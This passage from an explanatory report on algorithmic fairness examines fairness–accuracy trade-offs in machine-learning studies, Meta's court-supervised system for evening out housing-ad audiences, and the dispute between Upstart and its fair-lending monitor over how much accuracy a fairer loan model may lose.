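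Some of these successes held only for a narrow range of list sizes. For diabetes, with base rates of 90% among women and 45% among men, only lists covering 5% to 10% of the patients worked. The range depended on more than the size of the base-rate difference. No list size worked for the Ukrainian German exam, where the outcome applied to 27% of rural pupils and 9% of urban ones, but lists of 5% to 55% of people worked for commuting times in the US census, where the racial groups' rates ranged from 49% to 69%. Base rates near 50% seem to widen the range. Splitting people into finer groups, such as by race and sex together, tends to narrow it, because the largest difference between subgroups is at least as big as the difference between the broader groups.

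The solver chose these lists using known outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that a fair list exists, but a real lender or school has to find one from predictions. Bell and colleagues leave that problem to later work. They also assume, without measuring it, that practitioners are comfortable with approximate fairness. If that is true, the result strengthens the case for guarantees with a tolerance, because an operator that gives up exact equality could promise several kinds of fairness together.

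### Fairness from better tuning

Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, also tried to make neural networks fairer without losing accuracy. They first trained 96 ordinary networks on each of four datasets and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 versions with each of two fairness methods, varying the usual settings and the weight on fairness. They kept the fairest version that was at least as accurate as the ordinary network on a separate set of records. The table gives the results on new data for one of the methods, which penalises a network if a second network can guess people's group from its predictions.

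| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy, ordinary and tuned for fairness | Gap in positive predictions, ordinary and tuned for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending | Race | 68.8%, 69.4% | 14.5 points, 2.6 points |
| Adult income | Gender | 85.4%, 85.6% | 18.4 points, 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing | Age | 89.7%, 89.7% | 1.0 point, 0.8 points |
| Patient health | Age | 86.0%, 86.4% | 39.7 points, 38.9 points |

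On the COMPAS data, this method removed most of the racial gap and accuracy rose slightly. Islam and colleagues think the ordinary network had overfitted, learning accidental patterns in its training data, and that the fairness penalty discouraged this. Tuning can also help because many models make a similar number of mistakes but on different people, so the operator can pick the one that spreads its mistakes most evenly.

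On the other three datasets, at least four-fifths of the gap remained. For the patients, the gap of nearly 40 points shrank by less than one point without a loss of accuracy. A version that was half a point less accurate than the ordinary network cut that gap to 30.8 points. Improvements that don't reduce accuracy are usually partial, and the researchers accept that the trade-off generally returns when an operator requires strong fairness. Achieving these improvements also takes a lot of computing, because it requires training ten times as many models.

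A larger and more recent comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from tuning. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, and tuned ordinary training just as carefully. Most of the fairness methods did not clearly beat ordinary training when judged on both accuracy and fairness. Accuracy and the gaps between groups also depended on the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) and on whether the model was pretrained. Earlier studies that used the same fixed settings for every method may therefore have credited fairness methods with gains that better tuning would have produced.

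Calling these models "ordinary" needs some qualification. Tan and colleagues trained them only for accuracy, but then picked the one that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. They therefore took fairness into account when choosing, and a team that looked only at overall accuracy might pick a different model.

The benchmark also favours a different goal from demographic parity, "fairness without harm", in which no group's accuracy falls below the ordinary model's. A form of data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, did best by this standard. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets, but the performance gap between groups grew on five of them, usually by less than a point. Every group gained, and the better-off group often gained slightly more. This avoids levelling down, but it would not satisfy an operator that had promised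 to close the gap.

Methods that target the gap directly closed more of it but reduced accuracy. In the CelebA dataset, the task was to judge whether people in celebrity photographs had wavy hair. Ordinary training was 86.6% accurate and scored 67 for demographic parity between men and women, on a scale where higher is fairer. A method that penalises the gap raised the score to 76 and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Another method raised it to 93 and lost more than six points. Because the methods differ, these results don't trace a single trade-off curve between fairness and accuracy, but they fit the pattern in which closing the first part of a gap sacrifices the least accuracy.

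Tan and colleagues tested large models that handle both images and text, and found that increasing a model's size usually raised average accuracy but did not consistently narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points as the model became about five times larger.

None of this retests bail or public services, since every dataset in the benchmark consists of images. The measured costs may also be partly an illusion where the labels are biased. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a school dataset that allows a better test, because the predictions of models trained on people's guesses about how pupils would do can be compared with the pupils' actual results.

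### Large costs behind a small average

Even if a fairness method reduces accuracy only slightly on average, an individual agency may lose much more. If ten agencies adopt the same method, nine could lose no precision while the tenth loses ten points, which would badly damage its programme even though the average loss is only one point.

Lamba and colleagues tried several other ways to make the models for the four public programmes fairer, and most were unreliable. One was to train many models and choose a fairer one. For the crowdfunding projects, this removed the gap but cut precision by nearly half. In Johnson County, the fairer choices lost a lot of precision and still left a disparity of 27%. In San Jose, no choice reduced the gap, however much weight the researchers put on fairness.

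This seems to conflict with the 2026 benchmark, where careful selection worked well, probably because the researchers had different goals. Tan and colleagues looked for a model that served each group about as well as possible, while Lamba and colleagues looked for full equality between groups and found few models that achieved it.

Other methods helped in some settings but not others. Removing the protected attribute reduced the gap for the students and the crowdfunding projects, had no effect in San Jose, and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair. Rebalancing the training data, which practitioners report doing often, sometimes helped in the two education settings but never produced a fair model in the other two. Adding a fairness constraint during training widened the gap for students, probably because it equalised error rates at the model's default cut-off, while the programme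 used a much higher one. In San Jose, which had the smallest dataset, training a separate model for each group lowered precision considerably and reversed the direction of the gap.

Only the methods that used group-specific cut-offs worked consistently, and applying them to a single model caused no large hidden loss of accuracy in any of the four settings. Defrance and colleagues report that Cruz and Hardt similarly found that no method that changed the data or the training achieved a better trade-off than applying separate cut-offs to the best available models.

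However, the method that loses the least accuracy, setting a separate cut-off for each group, may be unavailable when the groups are defined by race. It requires the agency to know each person's group and use it in the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific cut-offs in bail decisions would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Constitution's equal protection clause. Of the four programmes, only Johnson County's used race. The others compared neighbourhood incomes, students' ages and school poverty, which are less likely to raise the same objection. An agency that cannot set cut-offs by race would have to rely on methods that failed in some of these settings or lost far more accuracy.

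## Meta's housing ads and a legal target met for most ads

Separate cut-offs for each race may be legally risky, but an operator can also try to even out the totals for each group without using any individual's race. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built such a system for housing ads after the US government sued it for discrimination in 2022. Under a court's supervision, the system had to meet numerical targets for most ads, though not all. This is a rare case of a fairness guarantee in a very large commercial product. Outside tests suggest that the system evened out the audiences, but that each ad reached fewer people for the same money.

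### The lawsuit and the settlement

An online ad can miss part of the public at two stages. The advertiser first chooses who is eligible to see it, which is called targeting. Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see it, which is called delivery. An ad targeted at everyone in a city can still go mostly to white users if the algorithms predict that white users are more likely to click.

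According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta let advertisers target housing ads by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The complaint also alleged that Meta relied on such characteristics in its delivery algorithms and in a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, to stop using the tool for housing ads, and to build a system that would correct how Meta delivered those ads.

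The penalty was too small to matter to a company of Meta's size, so the pressure came from the threat of a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on how far the new system would reduce the gaps. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and both would return to their earlier legal positions. After a short extension, they reached a deal in January 2023, and the agreement ran for four years from June 2022.

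### How Meta measures an ad's audience

An impression is one display of an ad to one person. The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Two ratios describe each group's share:

- Eligible ratio: of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, from any advertiser, the share that went to the group.
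- Delivery ratio: of all the impressions of this particular ad, the share that went to the group.

The gap between them is called the variance, which has nothing to do with the statistical measure of the same name:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the ad's total impressions from women to men would bring the variance to zero. For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

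Because the eligible ratio counts impressions, people who see more ads count for more. If 100 eligible men saw 200 ads each last month and 100 eligible women saw 300 each, the target for men is 40% of the ad's impressions, even though they are half of the eligible people. When the variance is zero, the ad makes up the same share of the ads men see as of the ads women see, which is demographic parity measured over impressions instead of people.

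A 10% limit on variance still allows large gaps between groups. In the 40/60 example, men see the ad at two-thirds of the rate for women. The gap can be much larger for a small group. If a group has 15% of the eligible impressions but only 5% of the ad's, the variance can be 10% even though the group sees the ad at about 30% of everyone else's rate. Both cases would fail the Seldonian experiments' requirement that the ratio of rates be at least 80%.

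### Changing bids in the auction

Whenever someone is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that could fill the space. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $5 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta predicts a 4% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad is worth 0.25 for her and 0.15 for him. If the competing ad is worth 0.18 for each of them, Meta shows the housing ad to her but not to him, even though the advertiser never asked to target women.

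Meta's Variance Reduction System changes the result by multiplying the bid. If it raises the bid for the man by 40%, the ad is worth 0.19 for him and wins. Meta already used a similar multiplier to spread an advertiser's budget over time.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the procedure. The system makes no change during the ad's first batch of impressions. It then counts how many went to each group, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and compares them with the eligible ratios. During the next batch, it decides for each potential viewer whether to boost the bid, and it counts again at the end. Before it was used in live auctions, the system learned by trial and error in simulations which boosts tend to work.

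The system makes these decisions without data on any individual's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of each person's past behaviour on the platform to predict whether showing them the ad would shrink the gap. Meta uses sex, taken from users' profiles, and race, estimated from surnames and neighbourhoods, only in the group totals. It accepts that the summaries probably correlate with both. The system may therefore come close to setting different bids by group, much as the classifier trained on census data came close to group-specific cut-offs without using group membership as an input.

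Meta warned from the start that the system would leave some variance. Meta can't predict who will log on before a campaign ends, and a boost that reduces variance by race may increase it by sex. Variance is especially hard to reduce for ads with few impressions, because the system has fewer chances to correct it. If a batch is 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 corrections, while an ad with 150 allows only ten. Smaller batches would allow more corrections but would weaken the privacy protection.

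### A promise about a share of ads

The two sides therefore agreed on limits that a certain share of ads had to meet. Under the joint letter in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), the required shares rose in three steps over 2023. In the final step, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race.

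Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports Meta's results from May to August 2024. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid as the independent reviewer, with the government's consent.

| Ads | Group and variance limit | Required share of ads | Share that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
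| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target by at least three points. The targets required only a certain share of ads to comply, whereas the 95% confidence of a Seldonian algorithm limits how often a whole model turns out unfair. Meta knew that some ads would miss and could see which ones. It faced no limit on how far they missed, so an ad among the exempt 19% could be shown only to people of one race without breaking the terms.

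The terms also set no fine for missing a target. Meta would have to explain the failure and propose a remedy, and after two failed periods in a row the parties could start a dispute that might end in court. These consequences are milder than the written terms suggest, but Meta still promised more than any other operator discussed so far.

Guidehouse's own figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic and not the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data and found no bias in how Meta samples the eligible audience. It found that the results could change with the privacy noise and with the probability at which Meta assigns someone to a race. For the real ads, it concluded that undersized samples and missing data could not have changed whether Meta met the target, because their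 largest possible effect was smaller than Meta's margin.

### The same ad with and without the system

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own ads, which Guidehouse did not do. They had only the access any advertiser has. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label.

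The researchers could not use genuine housing ads, because Meta requires the label on those and may reject an ad without it. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They included the hair product and golf ads because these seemed likely to skew heavily towards Black women and white men, respectively.

The team drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records. Each had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so for the race tests the team took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

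Without the system, race variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Sex variance had much less room to improve, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 sex tests without the system.

The team couldn't see the real eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratios of the ads with the system on, which were 42% Black and 58% white. This is circular because it assumes the system works, and it may make the system look more accurate than it is. But they also estimated how many of the voters in each group Meta had matched to real accounts, which gave 43% and 57%, so the improvement on race seems solid.

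With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These figures largely reflect the same effect, because the budgets were the same. Reaching a tenth fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%.

It is uncertain how far the 12% applies to real housing ads. Some of the test ads were chosen for their skew, and an ordinary ad for a rental flat may need less correction. The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but this means competition from other advertisers may have differed. The system also usually did much better than the 10% limit required, so the 12% reflects more correction than was needed to meet it. But an operator that must satisfy 5% limits for many ads, with noisy measurements, has to aim well below those limits, as the lender did when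 it needed to pass a safety test.

### Levelling down in a live system

A lower total would matter less if the group that had been missing out saw more of the ad. Imana and colleagues checked this for the hair-product ad, which normally goes mostly to Black women. In four of six tests, both groups compared saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, without a matching gain for the other.

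This is a case of levelling down on a working platform rather than in a worked example. Six tests of one ad can't establish how common it is. But if housing ads behave the same way, some campaigns meet the legal limit while fewer people of either race, or of either sex, hear about the home.

Nothing in the targets discourages reducing variance by showing an ad to fewer people. Suppose men and women are equally eligible, and an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, each of whom sees it once. Cutting this to 390 of each would reduce the variance from 10% to zero, but 210 women and ten men would no longer see the ad. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta share the extra cost with advertisers.

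### Job and credit ads, where no target applied

Meta was legally required to correct only housing ads. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), who was Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced that the company had also launched the system for US job and credit ads. The settlement's targets did not apply to this voluntary extension.

Imana and colleagues tested it by running the hair-product ad on three audiences under each label. The share of impressions that went to Black users was:

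- 60% to 65% with no label;
- 55% to 60% with a job or credit label;
- 43% to 44% with a housing label.

Measured against the 42% baseline, the variance was one or two points with the housing label and 13 to 18 points with the job and credit labels. All the job and credit versions exceeded the 10% limit for housing ads, and Imana and colleagues describe them as comparable to having no system.

A guarantee and a voluntary improvement can rarely be compared at the same company, with the same technology and the same ad. Meta could have corrected job ads as thoroughly as housing ads, but in this test it didn't. The obvious explanation is that only housing ads had a legal target, and the cost to advertisers gives Meta a reason to do less where it can. But the test used one ad on three audiences, and the team compared who saw each version, not what each version cost. If the job and credit versions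 reached more people per dollar, Meta would have made the familiar trade of a smaller improvement for a lower cost.

### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues first criticize calculating the variance from impressions. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, half the impressions go to each sex. If the eligible audience also has equal numbers of men and women, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

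They also object that the targets give an ad with 1,001 impressions the same weight as an ad with a million, so Meta could in principle correct the small ads and leave the big ones alone. To see how much this could matter, the team examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. A platform that used its whole 19% exemption for race on its largest ads could therefore leave nearly four-fifths of impressions outside the 10% limit. If it chose the exempt ads at random, the figure would be 19%.

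That example shows what the terms permit. It uses political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, and the study gives no evidence that Meta has done this. The available evidence mildly suggests that it hasn't. Meta expected the system to work better on larger ads, because they allow more rounds of correction, and in Guidehouse's figures ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider set. Neither source breaks the results down further by size, so an exemption for the very largest campaigns would not be visible in them. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would close the loophole.

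The system also does not address disability or national origin, or combinations such as race and sex together, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn. An ad could meet the targets for race and for sex even if Black women rarely see it.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tested whether the higher cost was unavoidable. They divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

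A likely reason is that each small campaign can look for the cheapest viewers within its own group, whereas Meta's system intervenes partway through a campaign, using noisy counts and without data on who belongs to which group. If so, some of the 12% comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. Meta would then be another operator that starts short of the frontier and could improve on both measures.

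The experiment doesn't show that splitting the budget equally would have satisfied the settlement. The published results cover reach and cost, and the team cautions that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. A method that evens out the audience less can easily be cheaper. If the targeted audience isn't evenly divided, the budgets would also have to match each group's share of the eligible audience instead of being equal.

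A landlord could not do this alone either, because Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender or by interests that appear to describe a race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using the race estimates it already makes. But on the advice of outside privacy and civil rights experts, Meta designed those estimates to produce only group totals, and to run a campaign for Black women it would need to know which users to include. Separate campaigns by race might also face the same objection as separate cut-offs. The experiment suggests only that a cheaper design may exist.

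### Meta's case, and the position after June 2026

Meta presents the system as a substantial but imperfect correction, and raises fair questions about the goal. The eligible ratio does not account for how interested people are. If one group cares much less about a certain kind of job, equal delivery may push out ads its members would have found more useful. Meta also points out that advertisers can move to platforms without such safeguards, where the inequality would continue. These points are stronger for jobs than for housing, where, as Meta says, people's preferences may reflect a history of discrimination.

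On cost, Meta's paper says only that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on competing ads and on quality. That can be true of a single auction even if the average cost goes up. The reports to Guidehouse contained no cost data, so the official checks could not have detected the increase that Imana and colleagues found.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. The parties could have asked the court to change the agreement, but there appears to be no public notice of an extension, so the targets and outside reviews have most likely lapsed. The published record of compliance runs only to August 2024, the end of the period covered by the last of five Guidehouse reports listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case. That page was last updated in January 2025.

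Meta does not appear to have announced whether it still runs the system, or how strictly. It has kept the special category for housing ads, judging by the copy of its help page that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in September 2026. But the category also triggers Meta's restrictions on targeting, so we can't infer from it what happens in the auction.

An outsider could find out fairly cheaply, since the 18 race tests needed two $20 ads each, or $720 in all. If ads with a housing label now reach audiences more like those the job and credit versions reached, Meta has let its guarantee weaken into a partial improvement.

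## Upstart's dispute over how much accuracy a fairer loan model may lose

Upstart, a US lending platform, let outsiders test its loan model under a private agreement that left it free to refuse their advice, whereas Meta had to meet numerical limits under a court's supervision. The testers found a version that would approve more Black applicants but predict slightly less accurately. The two sides never agreed on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough to accept.

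### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's machine-learning model estimates how likely borrowers are to default or repay early from their education and credit records. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for credit than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024).

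Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students matched the others on average. The monitor tested only the amended model, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

The monitor's first report, in April 2021, covered the law and the history of the dispute. The second, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but that gap was below the monitor's threshold for concern, as were differences in interest rates. The monitor found no sign that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, but it couldn't examine the combinations of inputs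 that the model forms internally.

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found that the approval gap for Black applicants persisted and identified a fairer model that Upstart could probably have used. By then Upstart had updated its own model, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models rather than that one. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of how much accuracy a fairer model may lose.

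### The three legal steps

US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes using race as an input to a credit model, from disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The monitor applied the three steps that courts and regulators had long used:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
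2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. Could a different model serve that need with a smaller disparity?

If the answer to all three is yes, keeping the existing model may be illegal. The different model in the third step is called a less discriminatory alternative. In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the plaintiff has to show that the alternative exists.

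The doctrine sets no maximum gap between groups. A lender may keep a large gap if no alternative serves its business as well, but it must make improvements if its business can tolerate the lost accuracy. This is closer to a legal duty to make partial improvements than to a fairness guarantee, and how much a lender must improve depends on how much loss counts as tolerable.

For the first step, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The invented lender approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of 0.67. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The monitor set its threshold at 0.90 and required the gap to be statistically significant. It reasoned that a lender can build and test alternatives to an automated model fairly easily, whereas an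 employer may struggle to know whether a different hiring test would work.

The choice of threshold can make a considerable difference to how much accuracy a lender loses. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the invented lender would have to approve 48% of group B, which would lower its accuracy by 0.4 points. Reaching 0.90 would mean approving 54% and losing 1.3 points, because the lender would run out of applicants close to the cut-off. But a ratio below the threshold only obliges the lender to look for an alternative, and doesn't show that it has broken the law. The monitor noted that credit models often fall short for at least one group.

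Upstart's approval gap also depends on the banks that fund its loans. Upstart converts each prediction into an interest rate and rejects anyone whose rate would exceed every eligible lender's maximum. A bank with a high maximum approves more people but charges some of them higher rates, so the same model may produce an approval gap at one bank and a price gap at another. In the second report, the monitor used the terms of a large partner with the highest maximum, so banks with lower maximums may well have had larger approval gaps.

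### Searching for a fairer model

The monitor retuned and retrained Upstart's model on many different subsets of its inputs, measuring accuracy and disparities each time. It estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses to compare the results, but race was not an input to any of the models. This approach avoids the separate cut-offs that might count as disparate treatment, though it may lose more accuracy.

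The monitor would recommend an alternative only if it met five conditions:

- Its performance is not meaningfully worse than the existing model's.
- It passes the checks that a lender would normally apply to a new model.
- It doesn't create a significant disparity for another protected group.
- It doesn't worsen a significant disparity that another group already faces.
- It doesn't introduce a meaningful new bias against another group, such as predicting its members' risk much less accurately.

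Suppose an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor could accept it, because the ratio for women would still be well above 0.90. If the alternative instead lowered the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90, the monitor would reject it no matter how much the ratio for Black applicants rose.

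Upstart went on to adopt every condition except the monitor's version of the first.

### Two tests of the same model

Upstart measures accuracy by dividing its past loans into several parts, or folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. The error differs from fold to fold, so the average is uncertain. The monitor calculated the range within which the existing model's average error would fall about 68% of the time on similar data. It called this range the uncertainty interval, and it would accept a fairer model whose average error fell inside it.

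Upstart objected that this is the wrong comparison. It tests both models on the same folds and measures the difference between them directly. An invented example with five folds shows how the two tests can disagree:

| Fold | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
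| 5 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The interval for the existing model's error runs from 0.096 to 0.104. The fairer model's error of 0.103 is inside it, so the fairer model passes the monitor's test. But the difference between the two models' errors is 0.003 plus or minus 0.001, which is too large to attribute to chance, so the fairer model fails Upstart's test. Folds with borrowers who are harder to predict raise both models' errors. Subtracting one error from the other removes most of that shared variation, so the difference is much more precise than either average.

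Upstart has the better statistical argument about which model is more accurate. If a fold is hard for both models, its difficulty is no reason to doubt that one of them did worse. The monitor replies that a real difference can still be too small to matter in practice. Upstart already uses a model whose error might turn out to be 0.104, so it can't easily claim that an error of 0.103 would fail to serve its business.

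The uncertainty interval is an awkward measure of how much a loss of accuracy matters to a lender, though. It narrows as the lender gathers more data, even if the lender's finances haven't changed, and it widens for a model that performs erratically. In the third report, the interval was 10 points either side of the average on Upstart's confidential error scale when the monitor used five folds. It would have been about five points either side with the 15 folds that Upstart uses. Upstart's test may be too strict, because if any detectable loss rules out a fairer model, a difference of 0.0001 would be disqualifying given enough data.

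A lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a loss of accuracy it would tolerate. The monitor described institutions that already set such a limit, accepting up to a 5% deterioration in a standard accuracy measure, sometimes because they would not rebuild a model for a smaller decline. Upstart typically doesn't update its model for a gain of less than one point, which suggests that it also regards some differences as too small to act on, although that threshold is much smaller than the loss the monitor wanted it to accept.

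The law didn't settle how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. Under official commentary on lending rules, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less discriminatory method. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, while others required only that it serve the lender's legitimate needs. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. It also pointed to employment cases in which judges let employers treat nearly identical test scores as equal because small differences meant little.

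### What the fairer models would have done

The monitor focused on two alternatives, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. Both would have raised approval rates for Black applicants and somewhat lowered their average interest rates, so neither relied on levelling down. The third report estimated their effects on Upstart and on the banks and investors that fund its loans:

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
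|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Funders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Funders' annual return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which fell inside even the narrower version of the uncertainty interval. Model 4 fell outside the interval, but it would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, which the monitor did not report for Model 2. The monitor was therefore asking Upstart for a partial improvement. Removing the significant disparity altogether with Model 4 would have reduced funders' expected profit by more than three times as much as adopting Model 2.

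Upstart would have gained directly, because it earns a fee on each loan. Its funders would have borne the loss, and they could have taken their money elsewhere. A 3.6% fall in expected profit is hard to call immaterial, and the monitor conceded that a court might count it against Model 2.

However, the calculation assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, which puts any model whose predictions differ at a disadvantage. The existing model actually overpredicted defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, as did both alternatives, with Model 4 overpredicting least. Some of the extra borrowers might therefore have been more profitable than the estimates suggest. Nobody could check this directly, because Upstart has repayment records only for people who received loans.

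A fairer model can also hurt borrowers if it leads to loans for people who can't repay. The monitor found that Model 2 identified defaulters about as well as the existing model, so it was probably worse mainly at predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't harm borrowers. Model 4 involved a harder trade-off, because it would have wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay but missed more who would default.

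To test whether small differences in error persist, the monitor also trained a simpler pair of models on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on held-out loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts of the data. This supports the monitor's view, but not strongly, because the test covered a single quarter and the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to drop, which may have helped the fairer model.

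### Each side's best case

Upstart depends on outside money more than a bank that lends its own deposits does. Funders buy its loans because they trust its predictions, and they could invest elsewhere if returns fell slightly across a large portfolio. Upstart would then make fewer loans to everyone, including the applicants the fairer model was supposed to help. Upstart told American Banker that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional one, at interest rates 36% lower. If those figures are right, losing funders could harm Black borrowers more than the remaining approval gap does.

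Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, also said bank regulators had never indicated they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. He recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders stopped caring whether people could repay.

The monitor's best argument is that if all lenders followed Upstart's rule and insisted on equal performance, they would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and their testing programmes would risk becoming "window-dressing". Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on their chosen measure of accuracy, so an alternative tuned partly for fairness will usually score a little worse. Stephen Hayes, a partner at Relman Colfax, told American Banker that if you think half a percentage point on a development metric decides whether a loan business makes a profit, you are "probably kidding yourself".

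That warning is persuasive for a well-tuned model but less so for a poorly tuned one. A lender whose model is far from the frontier can find alternatives that are fairer and at least as accurate, as Islam and colleagues did on the COMPAS data. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify this, so the public record doesn't show whether Upstart's rule has produced a fairer model.

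In Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), Hoopes said that Upstart's measures meet the same fairness goals as the monitor's recommendations. The Legal Defense Fund, by contrast, said the outcome showed that regulators need to give more guidance.

### Acting at 0.90 or at 0.80

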